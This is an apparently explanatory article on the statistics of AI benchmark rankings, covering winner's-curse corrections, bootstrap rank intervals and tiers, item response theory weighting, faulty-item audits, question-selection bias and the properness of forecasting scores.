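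Simulations with 2 to 100 systems support that compromise. When true abilities were close or widely spread, the default's typical error was within 8% of the error from the best choice of m. When all 100 systems were tied, it was about 50% larger than the error from the best choice.

### Testing the correction

*SOTA or Luck?* tests the method on real results by randomly splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half, 200 times. One half determined the ranking and the correction, and the other half provided a fresh score for the winner. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before correction and by 0.73 after. The errors for second to fifth place fell by about half. Halving the number of tasks makes the winner's curse about 1.4 times as large, so 2.38 points overstates the problem on the full benchmarks.

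Another test used 100 simulated benchmarks that imitate SWE-bench Verified but have known true scores. The correction reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error for a single leaderboard fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The method therefore removes most of the systematic bias but can't determine how much luck raised a particular winner's score.

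### Rank ranges and tiers

The same resamples show how uncertain each system's rank is. A rank probability matrix has one row per system, which gives the share of resamples in which that system lands at each rank. A system's rank interval covers the middle 80% of the probability in its row. The researchers combine the matrix and intervals with the score corrections in a report called RULER, which they want leaderboards to publish next to the raw ranking.

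A snapshot of SWE-bench Verified from February 2026 had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. Their scores were overstated by an estimated 0.9 points, and correcting for this lowers both to 78.3%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed entry, which had scored 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. Both leaders' rank intervals ran from first to sixth place, and the fourth-placed entry's ran from second to 13th.

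RULER also sorts the entries into tiers. Starting from the top, it adds each entry to the current tier if all the rank intervals in that tier would still share at least one position. Otherwise, it starts a new tier. Thirteen entries share the top tier on SWE-bench Verified because all their intervals include sixth place.

The top tier has 13 entries with 80% intervals, 24 with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals. Because the rule uses a cutoff, the last entry in one tier may be practically tied with the first in the next. When systems share a tier, the benchmark can't determine their order, but this doesn't show that they are equally good.

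The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven records are doubtful evidence of progress, but they weren't necessarily false, since the previous leaders' scores were probably too high as well.

The table shows seven of the 14 benchmarks in the study.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in top tier |
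|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom service | 114 | 7 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 1 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

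The corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across all 14 benchmarks and exceeded 1 point on seven. Two benchmarks had a single system in the top tier, so a clear leader is possible even with 114 tasks. When the leaders are tied, halving the winner's curse takes about four times as many tasks, or about 2,000 for SWE-bench Verified.

### A ranking that held

On some leaderboards, most of the order survives resampling. MS MARCO is a Microsoft benchmark for search systems, which try to rank the best documents or passages first for each query. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, redrew the queries 1,000 times on both of the benchmark's leaderboards. The document leaderboard used 5,793 queries.

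The first-placed system never fell below third on either leaderboard. It stayed first in 91.2% of resamples for documents and 72.7% for passages. On the passage leaderboard, the fourth-placed system reached the top three in only 0.6% of resamples, so the top three are clearly separated from the rest. On the document leaderboard, the official baseline system ranked 38th in every resample.

First place was less certain. In a contest between two systems, the two-sided p-value is roughly twice the share of resamples in which the leader loses. By that rule, the document leader's p-value is about 0.18 and the passage leader's is about 0.55. When two systems are exactly tied, an ordinary bootstrap puts the observed leader first in 75% of resamples on average, so the passage leader's 72.7% is no evidence that it was better than the runner-up. Craswell and colleagues conclude that the top document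 system "is not there by luck". The results support this better if it means that the system is among the best few than if it means that the system is the best.

They also scored the document systems on 45 queries that did not count toward the public ranking. On these, the public leader's expected rank was third or fourth with MS MARCO's usual labels, depending on the scoring rule, and fifth or sixth with more thorough labels from professional assessors. Some drop is normal for a leader on new queries, and 45 are too few for a precise ranking. But the two sets of labels gave different ranks on the same queries, and a bootstrap of the public results could not have revealed that difference.

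### What resampling tasks leaves out

An interval from a single run already includes luck that affects each item separately, so the many papers that warn that their intervals don't include variation between repeated runs are only partly right. Alur and colleagues give this warning for their forecasts, and *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) gives it for one of its tests of robot-control models.

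A task bootstrap misses luck that affects many items at once. A server fault may spoil a whole run, and retraining a model with a different random seed may change its answers throughout the test. Forecasting has the same problem when questions share a cause. For example, redrawing the 16 Senate races can't produce an election in which the national swing went the other way.

A task bootstrap also can't separate the effect of rerunning the test from the effect of changing its tasks. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) reports both for several trained versions of a model, each run four times on 26 tasks. One version solved 11 or 12 tasks on its first round in every run, but the interval from resampling tasks, with all four runs of each task kept together, was much wider, at 7.5 to 15. Another version solved between 6 and 11 tasks depending on the run, and its interval was 4.75 to 12. *AI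 for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sensibly recommends resampling whatever the conclusion should generalize over. For a conclusion about new games, that means resampling games rather than attempts at the same game.

Changes in the harness, leaked test questions and developers who submit only their best results are also missing. *SOTA or Luck?* notes that its corrections treat all released answers and judges' verdicts as fixed, so the real uncertainty in its rankings may be larger.

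### Error bars in current papers

Most benchmark papers have not reported any of this. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and found that statistical testing was rare. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to a summary of the review in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The review covered articles from 2018 to 2024 and may have missed benchmarks that companies published outside academic venues, so the current share could be different.

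Error bars have become more common in AI developers' announcements, but many are hard to interpret. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, finds that most show one standard error either way, often without a label. Such a bar has about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but readers tend to treat it as nearly certain. If two systems took separate tests and their one-standard-error bars just touch, the p-value for the gap is about 0.16, compared with about 0.006 if their 95% intervals just touch. When both systems took the same test, neither kind of bar is a reliable way to judge the gap, because the gap's uncertainty depends on how their results are correlated.

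Arawjo found only one report with labeled 95% intervals, from the evaluation group METR. Anthropic described some of its error bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems" but didn't give the confidence level. Taken literally, that method resamples attempts at the same problems, so it measures the variance between runs but not the variance from the choice of problems.

Some new benchmarks still omit error bars. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares 32 combinations of models and coding harnesses on 77 game-development tasks, with one attempt at each. Its main results table has no intervals, and the top five combinations score between 70.5% and 72.5%. If scores on individual tasks typically differ from the average by 35 points, each combination's score has a standard error of about 4 points, twice the gap between first and fifth place.

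## Testing item weighting, difficulty adjustment and selection

Resampling measures how uncertain a ranking is without changing it. Evaluators can also change the ranking by weighting some items more than others, correcting scores for difficulty or choosing different items. The new ranking may not be better than the old one, but it is an improvement if it varies less between repetitions or agrees better with a known truth or another test.

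### How item response theory scores a test

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human exams. The version most common in AI research has two parameters per item. It gives the probability that system i solves item j as

P(i solves j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

θᵢ is the system's ability and bⱼ is the item's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, so a system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The discrimination aⱼ determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. As ability goes from half a unit below an item's difficulty to half a unit above, the chance rises from 18% to 82% if aⱼ is 3, but only from 44% to 56% if aⱼ is 0.5. If aⱼ is 1 for every item, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model with items as opponents.

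Once the item parameters are known, a system's most likely ability is the θ at which

Σ aⱼuⱼ = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ)

where uⱼ is 1 if the system solved item j and 0 if it did not. The left side adds up the discriminations of the solved items. The right side is the total that we would expect from a system of ability θ, and it rises with θ. Systems that attempted the same items therefore rank in the order of their left sides, so each solved item counts in proportion to its discrimination.

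Difficulty affects that order only when systems attempt different items. Otherwise, solving a hard item counts no more than solving an easy one with the same discrimination.

### Five items out of 100

Suppose 5 items in a set of 100 have a discrimination of 3 and the other 95 have one of 0.5. Those 5 items carry 15 of the total weight of 62.5, or 24%.

The five items' share of the statistical information is larger still. An item's Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), measures how precisely the item locates a system's ability. It peaks at a²/4, when the item's difficulty matches the system's ability. If all 100 items are at their peak, the five supply 11.25 of the 17.19 units of information, or 65%.

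| | Share of items | Share of weight | Share of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 items with a = 3 | 5% | 24% | 65% |
| 95 items with a = 0.5 | 95% | 76% | 35% |

Weighting can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose system J solves one more of the five items than system K, and K solves five more of the other 95. K leads by four items in a plain count. After weighting, J leads, because its one extra item is worth 3 points and K's five extra items are worth 2.5 in total.

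The weights give an effective item count of 57 rather than 100. Concentrating the weight this way helps if the estimated discriminations are right, because the weighted score is then as precise as a plain average over 176 items of the same mix. But if all the items are equally good and their estimated discriminations differ only because of estimation error, the weighted score is only as precise as a plain average over 57 items.

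The five items also keep the same weights when they provide little information about a system. A system two units above their difficulty should nearly always solve them, so they supply under 2% of the information about it if the other 95 items still match its ability. An accidental failure on one of the five still lowers the system's score as much as failing six ordinary items.

### Matching items to each model

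Computerized exams often choose each question based on the test-taker's previous answers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, then gives a new language model the item that is most informative at its current estimated ability, updates the estimate and repeats.

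They tested it on six models, at 61 to 94 points in each model's training. They measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark of similar abilities, and how much scores jumped from one point in training to the next, relative to the total change over training. Lower is better for both measures. The table gives the averages for tests of 100 items.

| Method | Distance between ranks | Jumps during training |
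|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement in ranks came from estimating ability, and most of the improvement in stability came from choosing items adaptively. Weighting randomly chosen items sometimes made scores less stable. It increased the jumps from 3.8 to 12.0 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and also increased them on two of the other five benchmarks. A few heavily weighted items dominating the random sets could explain this, but the experiment didn't test it.

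Adaptive selection therefore made scores more stable, and the better agreement with a second benchmark suggests that the new rankings were also better. The size of the gain in stability is less certain. By the same measure, accuracy on the full benchmarks (23.8) was less stable than accuracy on 500 random items (10.2), even though using more items should reduce noise. The likely reason is that the measure divides by the total change over training, so it becomes very large for a model that hardly improves.

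The experiment also didn't test whether adaptive selection correctly orders two finished models of similar ability. The models may answer different items, so item difficulty no longer cancels out and the comparison depends on the fitted difficulties. Hofmann and colleagues tried stopping each test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighboring models, which took from about 20 to more than 80 items. If two models were separated by exactly that gap and each had a standard error equal to it, the test would still put them in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

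### Rankings that are merely different

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) compares rankings by estimated ability with rankings by plain accuracy, using 140 models on a set of 500 math problems and 2,211 models on six other benchmarks. The two rankings differed more on benchmarks where discrimination was spread more unevenly across items.

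The model makes this result likely. If every item had the same discrimination, weighting would change nothing. Qu and colleagues measured unevenness by the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. The effective item count is n/(1 + CV²), so a higher CV means fewer items determine most of the score. In the 100-item example, the CV is 0.87.

Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B rose substantially in the new MATH ranking, and Qu and colleagues suggest that accuracy may underestimate them. But they didn't check either ranking against other tests of mathematical ability or measure whether the new one was more stable, so it's unclear whether the new ranking is better.

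The main contribution is a faster way to fit the model. It was 41 to 86 times as fast as the fastest alternative. A standard program failed to produce estimates for four of the six large benchmarks.

### Finding faulty items

If stronger models are only slightly more likely, or even less likely, than weaker ones to get an item right, its answer key may be wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for such items among 20,986 questions.

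They extended the formula with a floor, to account for correct guesses, and a ceiling, the chance that an extremely strong model gives the official answer. They then fitted the formula to each item twice, with the ceiling at 100% and at 0%. They flagged an item if the 0% ceiling fitted better, because this meant stronger models were less likely to give the official answer.

This analysis flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could fit. Excluding questions with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. For example, one official answer was that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

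GPT-5.4 provided the verdicts behind the 95% figure after comparing the judgments of several strong models, so the verdicts are not independent of the disagreement that the method detects. A much simpler method, listing the items on which the ten strongest models most often disagreed with the answer key, reached 91.5%, so the extra precision from item response theory is modest.

The audit found faulty items but did not test whether removing them makes rankings more stable. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' answers, benefited from these items. It agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference tests, compared with 38% for its peers. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, an advantage of 40 percentage points on those items would add 2 points to the total score, enough to decide many close rankings. Land and Bikel suggest that the model may have seen the labels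 in training, but they couldn't inspect the training data.

Adaptive selection also tends to avoid faulty items, because such items discriminate poorly. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabeled questions in their adaptive 100-question MMLU tests, compared with 0.75 in random ones.

Removing flagged items automatically is risky. If strong models share a misconception, a correctly labeled question looks exactly like a mislabeled one. Deleting it would take credit away from the rare model that got it right, so someone should read the flagged items first, as Land and Bikel recommend.

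### Where the weights come from

An item's discrimination depends on the set of models used to estimate it. Hofmann and colleagues excluded fine-tuned and merged versions of existing models from the fit because clusters of similar models could distort it. They also found that a single ability scale for all six benchmarks could hide real changes. As training went on, Amber-6.7B became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its estimated ability on the combined scale still rose, because the fit gave more weight to TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend.

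A small sample of models can make useless items look excellent. Suppose eight models each have an even chance of solving an item, whatever their ability. About 2.7% of the time, every model above some rank will solve the item by chance and every model below it will fail. Among 500 such items, about 14 would look perfectly discriminating, and an unrestricted fit would give them unlimited weight. Researchers prevent this by limiting the weights or by assuming in advance that extreme weights are unlikely.

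Running the same models again reduces noise but doesn't add new models to the sample, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. They propose using the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, where available, which carries more information than a pass or fail. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with only right or wrong answers. But when they combined MMLU results from two public sources, the estimated abilities shifted systematically with the evaluation protocol. Item weights can also reflect such differences in the harness, and Parupudi's results suggest that the most discriminating items are slightly more sensitive to them.

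Items with almost no discrimination cause a different problem, because their difficulty estimates can be extreme and imprecise. Programs often fit the log odds of success as cθ + β and then calculate the difficulty as −β/c. If β is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, a slope c of 2 gives a difficulty of −0.15 with a standard error of 0.1. A slope of 0.05 gives −6 with a standard error of 4, even before allowing for uncertainty in the slope. Land and Bikel kept difficulty between −2 and 2 to avoid such extreme values.

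This instability does little harm to a ranking when all systems answer the same items, because the items with unstable difficulties have almost no weight. It does more harm if somebody uses the difficulties to pick a "hard" subset.

New models also make old parameters less useful. Items that none of the original models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, because the data can't be used to tell which are harder. A stronger model will quickly reach these items, so Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the parameters regularly.

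### Keeping only the hard questions

Removing items that every system solves, or every system fails, widens the gaps between scores without adding information. If the builders of the 500-task benchmark kept only the 40 tasks on which A and B disagree, A's lead would grow from 0.8 to 10 points, but its standard error would grow from 1.26 to 15.7 points, so the evidence that A is better would be no stronger.

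*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) cites a case in which researchers rescored the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified using only the tasks that some but not all of the top 20 had solved. The scores spread out and three pairs of neighbors swapped places, but exact paired tests found no significant difference between any neighbors before or after the rescoring. Dropping tasks on which the top 20 all had the same result can't change the order within that group, so each swap must have involved at least one entry from outside it.

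Selection can also penalize the models used to select questions. Some benchmark builders remove questions that too many models in a panel answer correctly. If the number of correct answers from the rest of the panel is exactly at the limit, the question stays only if the remaining model gets it wrong.

In a hypothetical panel of four equally good models, each has an 80% chance of solving any question in one half of the candidate set and a 20% chance in the other half. If the builders keep only the questions that at most one of the four solves, a panel member's recorded answers are right on 13% of the kept questions, while an equally good model from outside the panel gets 22% right.

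If this gap came only from random variation, a fresh run would remove it. On BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, Li found that part of the penalty carried over to the same models' answers under another prompt format. When one model family made up half the panel, other models from that family were also at a small disadvantage.

Li also examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU built partly by removing questions that a panel of models answered correctly. The remaining MMLU questions changed the order of models more than random sets or sets of similar difficulty did. The extra changes were mostly among models that scored close to guessing and among descendants of Llama 2, whose family accounted for half of the panel's votes. Li found no clear reversal among the panel members and the models not derived from them.

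A ranking on hard questions can be valid for hard questions. It becomes misleading when readers apply it to the whole task, or when they compare models that were used to choose the questions with models that weren't.

### Adjusting forecasts for difficulty

ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For market questions, this is the market price's squared error. For questions generated from datasets, Bastani and colleagues estimate difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model:

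Brier score of forecaster f on question j = αf + γⱼ + error

The model fits one number, αf, for each forecaster and another, γⱼ, for each question. Suppose forecaster L scores 0.05 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2, while M scores 0.16 on question 2 and 0.30 on question 3. L has the better (lower) average, 0.125 against 0.230. But M did better by 0.04 on question 2, the only one they share, and with no other forecasters the model puts M ahead by exactly that amount. It treats the remaining differences in their scores as differences in question difficulty.

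The adjustment can thus correct a misleading average, but it may also make a comparison between two forecasters depend heavily on the few questions that link them. Other forecasters who answered questions from both sets also link them. *Beyond Brier* notes that the adjustment leaves the order unchanged when everyone answers the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute validated the method with simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. Dominus reports the rank correlation between each score and the true ranking. The last column converts these correlations into the typical (root-mean-square) error in rank among 100 forecasters.

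| Score | Rank correlation with the truth | Typical error in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 | 12 places |
| Peer score | 0.81 | 18 places |
| Absolute Brier Skill Score (relative to a reference forecast) | 0.78 | 19 places |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 | 24 places |

This is evidence that the adjusted ranking is closer to the truth, which comparing two real leaderboards could not provide. It applies only as far as the simulated questions and forecasters resemble real ones. With a typical error of 12 places, forecasters ranked next to each other could also easily be in the wrong order.

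The market-based estimates of difficulty were more stable than the fixed effects. Dominus compared the published values of both for 2,987 market questions over five consecutive days and found that every fixed effect changed while none of the market-based values did. ForecastBench uses the fixed effects for these questions on a separate leaderboard.

Subtracting the market's error can overcorrect for question difficulty. When that error rose by 0.1 between questions, the average forecaster's Brier score rose by only about 0.067, so an average forecaster gets a better adjusted score on questions that the market found hard. The market's average error was 0.100 on the superforecasters' 57 questions and 0.077 on the whole pool. At that rate, the difference would improve the superforecasters' adjusted score by about 0.008, more than the gap between them and the leading AI system.

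That is probably too pessimistic, because the average includes many weak systems. Among strong forecasters, the advantage over the market depended much less on how uncertain the question was, and Dominus's correction for the mix of questions barely changed the superforecasters' score. Still, Good Judgment is right to call the comparison extrapolated rather than head-to-head.

### Weighting forecasting questions

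Item response theory can also handle probability forecasts. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, rounded forecasts to six values from 0% to 100% and modeled how likely a forecaster of given expertise was to receive each possible Brier score. Their estimate of a forecaster's expertise depends on the sum of the forecaster's Brier scores, each weighted by the question's discrimination.

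A model fitted to data from 241 forecasters and 157 questions in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research tournament, gave the questions discriminations ranging from 0.04 to 10.43. The most influential question therefore counted about 260 times as much as the least influential.

To test the weights, Bo and colleagues used three years of results to predict the fourth-year Brier scores of 130 forecasters. The expertise estimate explained 39% of the variance, and the plain past Brier score explained 37%. A difference that small among 130 people could easily be due to chance, so the weights changed the ranking without clearly improving it.

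The model also fitted poorly on 13 of the 32 questions where the status quo changed, compared with 7 of the 120 where it didn't. The poorly fitted questions had an average discrimination of 0.3, against 2.29 overall, so they carried little weight. Giving little weight to unpredictable shocks reduces noise, but it also gives less credit to anyone who predicted them.

### Dropping or capping the worst forecasts

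Weights that depend on the outcome can make honest forecasts a losing strategy. Suppose that an event has probability p, and that its question has weight w₁ if the event happens and w₀ if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the forecast with the best expected result is

p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀)

This equals p only if the two weights are the same. If the weight on a 10% event is a fifth as large when it happens as when it doesn't, the best forecast is about 2%. The forecasters in Bo and colleagues' data were trying to get a good unweighted Brier score, so weights applied later could not have affected their forecasts. A contest that announced such weights in advance would give entrants a reason to understate the probability of unlikely events.

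Dropping each forecaster's worst questions has the same effect. The table shows expected total Brier scores for 20 independent events, each with a 10% chance of happening.

| Forecast for every event | All 20 questions | Without the worst two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 1.80 | 0.59 |
| 3% | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.51 |

Forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe when every question counts. If the scoring drops each forecaster's two worst questions, even a forecaster who gives all 20 events a probability of zero beats the honest one, because on average only two of the events happen.

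Capping the loss on any one question is tempting under the log score. In the earlier contest between C and D, D would win if the loss on each question were capped at about 3.0, the loss for a forecast that gave the actual outcome a 5% probability.

But a forecaster who has reached the cap can go to 0% with no further penalty. With this cap, forecasting 0% gives a better expected score than an honest forecast for any event with a probability below about 13%. Raising the cap to the loss a 0.1% forecast would receive if the event happened lowers that threshold to about 0.3%, so a high cap is nearly harmless. In *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners*, Madani (2024) uses a bounded log loss for streams in which unfamiliar items keep appearing, and describes it as only approximately proper, meaning it only approximately rewards honesty.

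Metaculus limits the forecasts instead of the losses. A forecaster who wants to say 0% has to say 0.1%, and receives the slightly lower reward for 0.1% if the event doesn't happen. Reporting their true probability is therefore still the best strategy for forecasters whenever that probability is within the limits.

Rescaling scores can cause a similar problem. For a single question, ForecastBench's Brier Index equals 100 × (1 − |f − o|), where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who thinks an event has a 60% chance would maximize their expected score by saying 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged this when a reader asked whether the index still rewarded honesty. The ranking is unaffected because ForecastBench converts the scores only after averaging them.

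Organizers can safely leave out questions if they choose them before the outcomes are known and leave them out for everyone.

### Balancing categories and duplicates

A benchmark with many items of one kind measures mostly that kind. Giving each category the same weight fixes this but makes each item in a small category count for more. Suppose a benchmark has 450 items in one category and 50 in another, all independent and equally noisy. With equal category weights, each item in the small category counts nine times as much as one in the large category, and the total score is only as precise as a plain average over 180 items. This loss of precision is reasonable if users care equally about both categories, but equal weighting does not make the ranking more stable.

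The same problem arises when somebody combines whole benchmarks and several of them test nearly the same thing. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that AI developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Only about 10% of the possible scores existed. Their method fits a curve for each benchmark to put the scores on a common ability scale, then gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions:

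weight of benchmark i ∝ 1 / Σ similarity(i, j)

The sum includes the benchmark's similarity to itself, which is 1. Five identical entries with no other close neighbors therefore each get a fifth of the normal weight.

Lin and Lin tested this by adding four copies of a benchmark already in the collection. In some tests, the copies contained scores for only some of the models with scores on the original. The table gives the average number of places models moved.

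| Share of the original scores in each copy | Equal weights | Weights by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

When full copies of a benchmark were added, models moved about a third as far in the ranking under the new weights as under equal weights, although one model still moved 44 places. When the copies covered only 25% of the scores, the new weights did slightly worse than equal weights. If a model had reported a score on the original but none on the copies, the benchmark got only a fifth of the weight it should have had for that model.

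Calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks reported for that model, solved this problem. The average movement with 25% copies fell to 0.15 places.

Similarity-weighted rankings are more stable when a benchmark is listed twice, but they aren't clearly more accurate. When Lin and Lin predicted rankings on benchmarks left out of the fit, similarity weights and equal weights did about equally well. Using the full collection of benchmarks instead of a selection of ten improved the predictions, raising the average rank correlation by about 0.035 with either kind of weights.

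Related benchmarks can be worth keeping even if they share a fixed total weight. In a simulation that held the weight of each ability constant, adding exact copies left the error unchanged, while adding new independent measurements of the same ability reduced it.
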